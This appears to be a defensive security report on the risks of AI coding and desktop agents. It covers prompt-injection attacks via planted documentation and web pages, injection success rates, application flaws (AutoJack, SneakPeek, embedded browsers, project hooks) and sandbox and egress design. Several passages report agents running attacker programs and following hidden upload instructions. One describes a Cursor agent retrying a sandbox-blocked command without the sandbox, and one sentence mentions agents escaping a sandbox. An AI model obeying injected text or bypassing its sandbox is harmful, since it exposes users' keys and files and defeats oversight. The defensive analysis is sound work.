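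The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in modes where an AI reviewer, rather than the user, approves many of the commands. The researchers used no plug-ins, MCP servers or special settings. They added misleading documentation and a malicious program to a real open-source library, then asked the agents to test the library's security. The documentation presented the program as part of the project's normal checks, and the agents ran it without asking the user.

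The documentation contained what looked like helpful advice about the job the user had assigned, so running the program seemed to be part of the review. It contained no order that conflicted with the user's request. AI Now contrasts this with a May 2026 case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library, added an instruction for agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped that blunt instruction, but other agents did not.

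In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not belonging to the original library, but the agent ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained a prompt injection, neither model found one. Asking the agent to check a project for injections is therefore a poor substitute for limiting what it can do there.

AI Now reports that the attack worked "numerous times" but gives no count of successes and failures, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The attack that worked on Sonnet 4.6 also worked on the other three models without changes. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

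Other researchers have reached the same result by similar routes. *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (OECD, 2026) describes a demonstration in June by Mozilla's 0DIN team, in which a repository that looked clean led Claude Code to run commands that gave an attacker remote access to the machine. The problem also predates these models. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists products in which the researcher Johann Rehberger had found injection flaws in August 2025, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

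AI Now recommends that agents not read untrusted material while they can run code or reach sensitive systems. Taken literally, this would rule out most programming with agents, since nearly every project includes code from strangers. A less drastic rule is to review unfamiliar code only in a disposable environment with no keys and no access to private accounts. AI Now correctly objects that sandboxes have flaws too, but it ended its test once the program was running and did not try to escape a sandbox. Even an imperfect sandbox would have kept the program away from the owner's files unless the attacker had a second flaw to exploit.

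### Measured success rates

Model developers now publish success rates for injected text, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates depend on the setting, the number of attempts, and whether the developer turned on extra safeguards, such as separate programs that scan incoming text or block suspicious actions.

| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
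|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Not given with the figure | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios | Not given with the figure | 0% |
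| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's combined test | 1 | Not given with the figure | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's combined test | 15 | Not given with the figure | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's combined test | 15 | On | 8.5% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's card, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the one for Fable 5. The browser result for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier (2026) quotes Opus 5's scores on the test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their resistance, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan test used 1,810 attacks and combined the results for coding, tool use and screen control into a single figure.

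A single score for a model can mislead. An owner who read only Opus 4.6's coding score would have thought it immune to injection, but when it operated the screen, attacks succeeded in more than half the cases even with safeguards on. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection, across coding, screen control and browser use. The gap between settings may have narrowed, but for anyone who turns on screen control, a screen-control score is still a better guide than a coding score.

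### Which comparisons are valid

A comparison between models is sound when the same tester ran the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. In Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's card reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair is good evidence that the developer's newer model resists these attacks better than its older one.

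Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not soundly comparable, even though both come from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests must differ in some other way, such as the choice of attacks or the safeguards.

Comparisons over time can also be unreliable. Digital Applied gives Opus 4.8 a coding score of 2.09%, whereas the older Opus 4.6 scored 0% in February. The change could be due to a weaker model, a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

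Attack success rates also depend on whether they count individual attacks or test environments. For an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest safeguards. Because these percentages count individual attacks, the attacker could have succeeded at least once in far more than 1.4% of the environments. OpenAI's internal test also counts individual attempts, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's evaluations for the score, so the score may be less informative about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

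The figures also apply only to Astra, not to other models in the same product line. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the score for another model in that line. If both scores come from the same internal test, GPT-6 Sol fails nearly 14 times as often as Astra, and a user who switches models to save money might not realise this.

Independent results covering many models are the best basis for choosing between developers, and Gray Swan has launched a public tracker of them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. For someone choosing a freely downloadable model to keep data on their own machine, results like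 Nemotron's are a risk to weigh against that privacy.

A score of zero needs the most careful interpretation. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might face, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a test commissioned by Anthropic found a 0.00% success rate against Claude Code across 72 scenarios run ten times each. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. The commissioned test may have been accurate for its 72 scenarios, but the researcher was free to look for one it didn't include.

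The choice of test task can also affect how often attacks succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places its attacks inside long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company claims higher success rates against leading models than other tests report. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but its tasks are closer to what people ask Cowork or Codex to do than tests that use a single web page.

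### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 95% in 300. At the 0.21% attack success rate implied by Astra's internal score, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 19% chance.

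Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Readers can check this because some published tests report results for both a single attempt and many. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
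|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts in every row, and the gap is widest after 100 or more attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of a test's scenarios have a 2% chance of failure per attempt and the other half can't fail, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where 1% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do, repeated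 attempts don't raise the attacker's success rate.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker, because someone who sees why one message failed can write a better one with a higher chance of success. They can do this in private, as Zenity's researchers did with their calendar invitation, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim then receives one message, but its chance of success may be far above the published rate for a single attempt. The same message may also work on thousands of other people who use the same model with similar settings.

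The formula is therefore a rough guide to what repeated attempts can achieve, and its estimate can be too high or too low. An attempt is a hostile text that the agent reads, so an agent that handles 500 harmless emails has faced no attempts. For each path on the list, the assessor should note how easily a stranger could try again. An attacker can send a new attempt to a public support mailbox every minute for free, but one who uses the README in a fixed, already reviewed version of a library gets no further chances until the owner updates the library.

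## Checking the application's own openings on the machine

The injection scores in system cards measure how often hostile text changes what a model does. They don't cover flaws in the desktop application, which can let an attacker read files or start programs before the model has read anything, or while the model does exactly what the user asked. So an assessment also needs an ordinary software check that records which other programs and web pages can communicate with the application, and what the application starts on its own.

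| Opening | How to find it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Local services | List the programs waiting for connections, using Resource Monitor on Windows or the `lsof` command on a Mac or Linux | Whether the service requires a login or secret token, and whether a request can start a program |
| Embedded browsers | Look for preview panes and built-in browser tabs | Whether the installed version includes the latest security fixes, and which local files a page can read |
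| Links from a browser to the app | Look for browser extensions, native messaging files and remote-control features | Which extensions and signed-in accounts can send commands |
| Project settings that launch programs | Read the project's hidden settings folders in a plain text viewer | What starts when the agent opens the folder |

Owners can find out which of these openings an application has, turn off the ones they don't use, and keep the rest up to date, but few can test it for unknown flaws.

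### Local services and the loopback address

Many developer tools run as a small server on the user's computer and accept connections over loopback. A web page open on the same computer can try to connect to this server, but designers often assume that only the user can, because other computers can't reach the address. The usual defence is an origin check, in which the browser labels the connection with the page's origin and the server refuses any origin that isn't on its list.

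In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack called AutoJack that got past such a check in AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for building prototype agents. The researchers built an agent that summarises web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a page they controlled. When the agent opened the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose. The model didn't have to follow a hostile instruction once the page was open.

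AutoJack combined three weaknesses in the part of AutoGen Studio that manages MCP servers:

- **Origin.** The service accepted any connection labelled as coming from the same computer.
- **Login.** The code that checks logins skipped the MCP service because its designers expected the service to do its own check, which it never did. A developer who turned on a login protected the rest of the application but not this service.
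- **Command.** The service read the command for starting an MCP server from the connection address and ran whatever program it named.

If the developer had opened the hostile site in an everyday browser, the browser would have labelled the connection with that site's origin, and AutoGen Studio's origin check would have refused it. Microsoft argues that the check fails for an agent's browser because that browser runs on the developer's own machine, so whatever it loads inherits the machine's local identity.

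Microsoft asserts this step without showing which origin the agent's browser sent. A standard browser takes the origin from the page's address, wherever the browser runs, so running on the same machine doesn't fully explain why the connection was accepted. The argument is clearer for the code-running tools that Microsoft also mentions, because a program outside a browser can send any origin. An origin check works only if the origin sent is accurate, so it can't replace a password or a secret token.

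AutoGen Studio's maintainers fixed the problem in update b047730. The application now stores the command in advance through a separate request. The connection supplies only an identifier, and the service rejects any it doesn't have stored. MCP requests also go through the normal login check, though this helps only if the developer has turned on login.

The affected code never reached a published package. Microsoft inspected the version that people install from the Python Package Index, the standard source of Python software, and did not find the MCP service in it. Only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main GitHub branch before the fix were exposed. There is no evidence that AutoJack harmed anyone, but it is a warning about a common design.

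Code editor extensions have put similar openings on many more machines, even without an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports on Live Server, an extension with over 72 million downloads that previews web pages through a local server. OX Security found that an attacker could steal files from a developer who followed a malicious link while Live Server was running. The flaw also affected Cursor, which is built on Microsoft's editor VS Code. OX said in February 2026 that the flaw was still unpatched and the maintainers hadn't answered reports it sent the previous summer. Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in its own Live Preview extension in September 2025.

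The simplest precaution is to stop preview servers and prototype tools when they're not in use. Microsoft also suggests separating the browsing agent from the developer's account by using a different user account, a container or a virtual machine. A container or virtual machine normally has its own loopback address, so a page opened there can't use loopback to reach services on the host. A second user account shares the host's loopback address, so it can reduce the damage to files, but a page opened there can still reach those services.

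### Desktop apps built from web pages

Many desktop agents are built with Electron, a framework that packages a Chromium browser with the application's own pages. The developer can give those pages abilities that no website gets, such as recording the screen. This is safe only if a page from outside the application can never load in the same window.

*Turning Cluely into Malware* (Pedhapati) describes a flaw that the security company Hacktron found in July 2025 in Cluely, an assistant that watches the user's screen and listens to meetings. Clicking a link in one of the assistant's answers replaced the whole application window with the linked page. Another Cluely window blocked such navigation, but the main window, which displayed the answers, did not. The application also let any page in the main window send requests to its privileged part. Hacktron's test page used this access to take a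 screenshot and record ten seconds of audio without any sign to the user.

An attacker could get the link into an answer through prompt injection, for example in an interviewer's question. The user still had to click the link, but had no sign that an ordinary link would expose the microphone.

Pedhapati adds that an attacker could then have run any program, because Cluely's settings didn't turn on Electron's sandbox for web pages. This is less certain, because Electron has turned that sandbox on by default since version 20, released in 2022. A missing setting leaves pages unprotected only in older versions or if the developer disabled the sandbox elsewhere. Hacktron demonstrated this stage of the attack on the chat application Discord, not on Cluely. Hacktron hasn't followed Cluely since, so its findings don't describe the current product.

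### Five embedded browsers

Coding agents now include browsers of their own, in which the agent can preview a web page it has built or read documentation. Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, published a study of five of them on October 29, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, the company tested whether each one kept three rules that an ordinary browser enforces:

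- A web page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file opened as a page cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

Each of the five products broke one of them.

| Product | What a page could do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program after the user pressed Enter once | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Put a false address in the address bar | Fixed October 13 in version 1.1.29 |
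| Codex | Read any file the user could | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read files outside the project folder | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read files outside the project folder | Fix not confirmed in the study |

The file-reading attacks and the Cursor attack both began with something that looked routine. For the file-reading attacks, the researchers made a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant follows the README and offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected keys, access tokens and other files and sent them out. Claude Desktop and VS Code confined the page to the project folder, but not the background scripts it could start. Codex had no folder limit.

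Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that users who trust the agent also trust the link it offers. An ordinary browser restricts local pages much more tightly, so opening an unfamiliar page there is safer than clicking the agent's link.

In Cursor, a web page displayed a harmless-looking "Start setup" button and hid a command behind it for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, the user pressed Enter, and the researchers' program started. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent retried without the sandbox. The attack's success depended on which model Cursor was using, and it didn't work every time. The study doesn't report a success rate.

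Copilot's flaw was better suited to stealing passwords. The researchers' page showed a fake sign-in form under the address github.com/login. The agent received the same false address, so asking it to confirm the site wouldn't have helped.

### Patches since the study

Codex and VS Code users had no fix to install when the study came out. Forever had reported the Codex flaw to OpenAI on July 27 and received no reply. Microsoft had declined the VS Code report. Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0, dated October 28, or Codex 0.166.0, dated October 29. Nobody appears to have reported a fix by early November.

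Cursor did not publish an advisory or say which version contains the fix, so its users should install a release from after October 1. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026), named after Forever's term for this class of flaw, notes that the researchers had confirmed the Copilot problem in version 1.1.27.

Claude Desktop is harder to judge. Anthropic rejected Forever's report of July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Noma later published a flaw called SneakPeek in the preview pane of Claude Code Desktop, the coding part of the application. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma used a background script to get around Anthropic's first patch, and that version 1.30096.1 contains a comprehensive fix. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the fix to August 2026. SneakPeek is similar enough to the flaw Forever reported that it is probably the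 one in the report Anthropic accepted. If so, Claude Desktop was already patched when Forever's study appeared. Users should have at least that version either way.

SneakPeek also needed less from the user than Forever's attack. The user only had to ask Claude Code to review or edit a malicious report, because the application displayed the page automatically. The preview pane blocked scripts in small files but not in files larger than 256 KB, which it handled differently. It could have exposed the user's keys even if the model summarised the report without error.

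Browser agents can have the same kind of flaw when their makers give a web page extra abilities. Google's Chrome browser let the Gemini web page read local files, take screenshots and use the camera when it ran in the browser's Gemini panel, but not in an ordinary tab. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a browser extension could alter the page inside the panel and so gain those abilities.

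### Native messaging between Claude Desktop and browsers

A browser extension normally can't start a program on the computer. Chrome and related browsers make an exception called native messaging, which some password managers use to connect their extension to their desktop application. The application places a small file in the browser's settings folder. The file names a local program and lists the extensions that may use it. When one of those extensions makes a request, the browser starts the program, which runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's rights.

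Claude Desktop uses the same mechanism to connect to Anthropic's browser extension, which has passed seven million downloads, according to aicentral's *open sesame*. *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, repeats and extends claims that the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff made about this link in April 2026. Antiy says the Mac application installed the file for seven browsers without asking, even for browsers that weren't on the computer, and put it back if the user deleted it. Antiy also says Anthropic later added a switch for authorising the link.

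Anthropic's guidance confirms only part of this. The desktop app must be open for browser tasks, which is consistent with a local link between the app and the browser but doesn't show whether the app asked for permission before installing the file. A Mac owner can test the claim by looking for a file with "anthropic" in its name in the browser's `NativeMessagingHosts` folder, deleting it, restarting Claude Desktop and checking whether it returns.

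Antiy's evidence doesn't fully support its assessment of the danger. The file accepts requests from only three named extensions, so a web page can't use the link directly, and the link does nothing until the user installs one of them. The route to remote intrusion that Antiy describes is theoretical. Antiy supports it with the 11.2% success rate for prompt injection that Anthropic published in August 2025 for an early preview of its extension, long before the Opus 5 results.

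If Hanff and Antiy are right about what the application did, the complaint about consent is stronger. An owner who installs a desktop app has no reason to search every browser's settings folder for changes, and can't inventory a link they don't know exists.

### Commands that arrive through a web account

Claude Dispatch let people send work to Claude Desktop from a phone or browser. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (Forever Security, November 4, 2026) reports that any browser extension able to control the claude.ai website could use Dispatch to run code through Claude Desktop. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the extension could also approve the agent's prompts. The code could run on a different computer from the one with the extension, as long as both computers were signed in to the same Claude account.

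An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser with permission to control claude.ai. Such an extension is already a serious problem because it can act in any web account it has permission to reach. Dispatch made it worse by giving the extension access to the host too. An employee could expose a work laptop by signing in to a personal Claude account on it and installing a malicious extension in their browser at home.

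Anthropic was retiring Dispatch at the time of the report, but Weizman argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because Claude Code's remote control and Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the computer. That ability is what makes these features useful, so the owner has to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk. Owners who use remote control can reduce the risk by signing in from a browser profile with no other extensions and by removing old computers from the account.

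### Programs that start before the first prompt

A downloaded project can start a program as soon as the user trusts its folder, before the agent has received any requests. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 3, 2026) demonstrates this in Codex and Claude Code. Neither case needed a reply from the model or the user's approval of a command.

Codex already guarded against one version of this attack by requiring users to review each hook a project defined, and to review it again if the definition changed. Datadog instead used a project setting for an MCP server. Codex started the program named in that setting when the project opened, which was enough to run the attacker's code even if the model never called the server.

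Datadog used a Claude Code project setting that controls where programs look for other programs. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup to learn about the project. With the setting changed, it ran a file named "git" from the project folder instead of the real Git. That file could pass the request to the real Git, so Claude Code kept working normally and the user saw nothing wrong.

Attackers already use this approach. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and VS Code then ran one of the project's tasks. In another case, three malicious software packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the developer reopened an affected project.

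Someone who has to open an unfamiliar project can check these places first:

| Location in the project | What it can start |
|---|---|
| `.codex` | MCP servers and hooks in Codex |
| `.claude` | Hooks, skills and substitute programs in Claude Code |
| `.mcp.json` | MCP servers |
| `.vscode` and files ending in `.code-workspace` | Editor tasks, including some that run when the folder opens |
| `.devcontainer` | Setup commands for a development container |

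A clean result doesn't prove that the project is safe. These settings can refer to files elsewhere in the project, and Datadog warns that no list of suspicious settings can be complete, because any program can define which settings it follows. Datadog sells a product for detecting such attacks, but its main advice is free to follow and applies to any unfamiliar code, which is to review it in a disposable environment without keys.

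A browser agent avoids this opening because it can display the project's files on GitHub without loading their settings or starting their programs. A browser is therefore a reasonable place to look at the project first.

### The dispute over workspace trust

Workspace trust, the prompt that asks the user to declare a folder safe, is the main barrier to these attacks. Vendors and researchers disagree about how much responsibility it transfers to the user. Anthropic and Microsoft cited it when they declined Forever's reports on the embedded browsers. Weizman told Help Net Security that in practice the prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because a project is unusable in an agent without trust and so everyone accepts.

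The same disagreement arose over GhostApproval, a flaw that the security firm Wiz found in six coding assistants. The flaw let a malicious project disguise which file an edit would change. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Yet Claude Code's approval prompt had named "project settings.json" after the agent had detected that the edit would change Claude's own settings. Anthropic has since added a warning, and from version 2.1.173 Claude Code identifies the real file.

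The vendors have a good argument when the danger comes from the project's own code. Building and testing a project means running its code, and no editor can reliably distinguish a harmful build script from a harmless one. Someone has to decide whether to run the script, and the user at least knows where the project came from. VS Code also has a restricted mode for reading untrusted projects, which turns off tasks, debugging and agents.

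That restricted mode also supports Weizman's point, because an agent can't help with the project there. Users also see the prompt before they can examine anything, and people who see the same question every day tend to stop reading it. "Zero protection" is still too strong, because the prompt protects anyone who declines it and only reads the files.

The dispute is about what the user agreed to. A developer who trusts a folder can reasonably expect its build script to run, but has no reason to expect that a page in the folder can read keys stored elsewhere, especially when VS Code and Claude Desktop both limit pages to the project folder. A failure of that limit is a flaw in the product, whatever the user clicked. Anthropic accepted Noma's report, which suggests that it took a similar view, at least of the preview pane. Datadog's examples are closer to what trust is supposed to permit, although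 few users would guess that trusting a folder also starts MCP servers.

Codex's separate review of hooks shows that vendors can ask users narrower questions. Extending that review to MCP servers would let users accept a project's files without starting its programs. The review covers only the hook's definition, not the contents of any script the hook runs.

Until vendors make such changes, users should assume that accepting the trust prompt lets the project's code run with the user's own access rights. Weizman advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to find the list of trusted projects on each machine and inspect the HTML files in them. Users should withdraw trust from a project when they finish with it, which also leaves fewer projects to inspect.

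## Choosing where generated code runs

The damage a program can do depends mostly on where it runs, whether the agent wrote it or a trusted folder launched it. Owners usually have five choices.

| Place | What it stops | What still passes | Setup and compatibility | What security software can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host without limits | Nothing beyond the account's ordinary limits | Anything the user could do | No setup, and all software works | Every process |
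| Operating-system sandbox | Changes outside chosen folders and, usually, network use | Reading most files, under common defaults | Little setup on a Mac, more on Windows; some commands fail | The code's processes on the host |
| Local virtual machine | Access to files the user hasn't shared with it | Damage to shared folders, and data sent to permitted sites | A second system to start and equip with tools | Usually only the virtual machine as a whole |
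| Cloud environment linked to the desktop | Direct contact between the code and the host | Actions through connected folders, apps and browsers | Little setup, but files go to the provider | None of the code's processes |
| Separate computer | Access to the main computer's files and logins | Damage to the second computer, its accounts and its network | A second machine to buy, set up and update | Every process, if the owner installs the software there |

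Owners of browser agents have fewer choices, because the agent's code normally already runs inside a web page or on a server. They instead choose whether the agent uses their everyday browser profile, a separate profile or a remotely hosted browser.

Running code on the host without limits has often been the easiest option. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined in September 2025. Windows users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on Full Access and let everything run.

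*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 were running their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects a smaller share of ordinary users to isolate their agents. However, 7 of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so some people counted as having no isolation did have a sandbox.

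In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, so even with a sandbox, it is safer to keep valuable keys off any machine where an agent works.

### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox runs each command on the host with fewer rights than the user has. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits. Codex and Claude Code both use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux.

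A sandbox that runs code next to the user's own tools and project files lets most development work continue as usual and commands start quickly. Anthropic reports that adding such a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stayed within its limits no longer needed approval.

The sandboxed code shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, so security engineers generally consider a virtual machine the stronger barrier. Prasakis agrees that virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, a common way of packaging software on a shared kernel, but treats whether they are stronger than Seatbelt as an open research question.

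### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI built one, which InfoQ (2026) described in June. Wiesen explains why the company rejected three existing mechanisms:

- **AppContainer** limits an application to resources it has declared in advance. Codex can't provide such a list, because a task may call for Git, Python, a package manager or any other program.
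- **Windows Sandbox** opens a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex needs to work on the user's actual project with the user's actual tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include this feature.
- **Mandatory Integrity Control** labels programs and files by how far Windows trusts them, and stops a low-trust program from changing a file with a higher label. Codex could have run its commands as low-trust and given the project folder the same label, but then every other low-trust program on the computer could have changed the project too.

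OpenAI's first working version used write-restricted tokens instead. Every Windows process has a token that records which account it runs under and what it may do. When a process tries to change a file, Windows checks whether its account has permission. If the token is write-restricted, Windows also checks a short list of identities stored in the token, and allows the change only if at least one of them has permission too.

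Codex added an invented identity called sandbox-write to that list. During setup, it gave this identity permission to change the project folder and any other folders the user had chosen, except for subfolders that hold Git's data and the agent's settings. If a command then tries to change a tax spreadsheet in the user's Documents folder, the user's account passes the first check, but Windows blocks the change because no identity on the list has permission there. The command can still read the spreadsheet because the second check applies only to changes.

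Blocking the network was harder because creating a Windows Firewall rule requires administrator rights, which OpenAI initially wanted to avoid requesting. The first version instead changed settings that many command-line tools check before they connect, so that their traffic went to an address where nothing was listening. This stopped Git and common package installers from connecting. Wiesen calls the block "advisory" because Windows didn't force programs to use those settings. Malicious code could ignore them, and some harmless programs that manage their own connections would ignore them too.

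Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem. Windows Firewall can apply a rule to a program or a user account, but not to an identity like sandbox-write that exists only in a token's list. A rule for Python would have blocked Python everywhere on the computer, and a rule for the user's account would have cut off the user's own browser and email.

OpenAI's solution was to run the commands under a different account. The setup program now creates two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and adds a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. The rule also covers any programs those commands start. Codex still uses write-restricted tokens to limit changes to files.

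Commands run under the new accounts can read keys stored in the user's profile folder unless the user blocks access to them separately. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, but OpenAI wanted to keep Codex's broad read access, so the setup program gives the new accounts permission to read the user's profile and other common folders.

The other drawbacks are mostly in setup, which needs administrator approval and can be slow in a large project because Codex has to change real file permissions. OpenAI kept the first version as a fallback, called "unelevated". According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the fallback has weaker network isolation and can't enforce every combination of file rules. Windows users can check which version they have in the `[windows]` section of Codex's settings file, where the stronger one is called "elevated". OpenAI says users can also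 run Codex inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, where it uses the Linux sandbox.

### One script under Codex's defaults

On the example laptop, which has a website project and a cloud key in the home folder, Codex is working on the project and runs a generated script. The script tries to read the key, change the terminal's startup file and upload the key to an unfamiliar site. In November 2026, Codex's documented defaults allowed commands to read almost anywhere and write in the project, with no network access.

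The script can read the key. If it prints the key, the harness adds the key to the next prompt and sends it to OpenAI. The network block doesn't prevent this because the harness runs outside the sandbox.

The script can't change the startup file because that file is outside the project. The script could still write to the computer's temporary folders, which are part of the workspace in Codex.

Uploading the key fails because the script has no network connection. Codex may then ask the user to approve running the blocked command with more access, and the upload could succeed if the user agrees.

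Even if the user refuses, the script can do harm inside the project. It could save a copy of the key among the website's files, and the owner might publish it with the next update. It could also add lines to the project's build script. OpenAI's documentation warns about such changes because someone may later run the file outside the sandbox. If the owner builds the website from an ordinary terminal, the added lines run with the owner's full rights and a working network connection.

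If the owner turns on network access so that Codex can install a package, and changes nothing else, the script still can't alter the startup file. But it can steal the key by reading and uploading it. Each row of this table changes one part of the setup.

| Setup | Read the key | Change the startup file | Upload to an unfamiliar site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Yes | No | No |
| Network on, any site | Yes | No | Yes |
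| Network on, listed sites only | Yes | No | No, but a listed site may accept the data |
| Defaults, with the key made unreadable | No | No | No |

Making the key unreadable is the best first change for this owner. If the owner later gives Codex network access, the script could upload parts of the project but not the key. The owner can block access to the key with a Codex permission profile, a reusable set of file and network rules that OpenAI still labels as beta. A rule such as `"~/.ssh" = "deny"` blocks a folder where many developers keep login keys.

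Codex ignores these profiles if its older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any active configuration file, so a rule can look correct and have no effect. Before relying on the rule, an owner can test it by trying to open a harmless file in the blocked folder with `codex sandbox`, which runs a single command under the sandbox's limits. Profiles apply only to commands, so MCP servers, connected apps and screen control need their own limits.

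### Controlling where data can go

Egress control limits where a program can send data over the network. In Codex, the user lists permitted domains, and a rule that blocks a domain overrides one that allows it. An entry of `*` permits every public site the user hasn't blocked, so it offers little protection against data theft.

Even a short list of permitted addresses can allow too much, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's API, so that address was on the list. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, using the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. Cowork's egress control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

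Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the company's interface only if they carry the session's own token. It now suggests assuming that permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. An owner can apply this by asking whether a stranger could receive files through an account on the site. Code-hosting and file-sharing sites fail that test, while a site that only publishes documentation probably passes.

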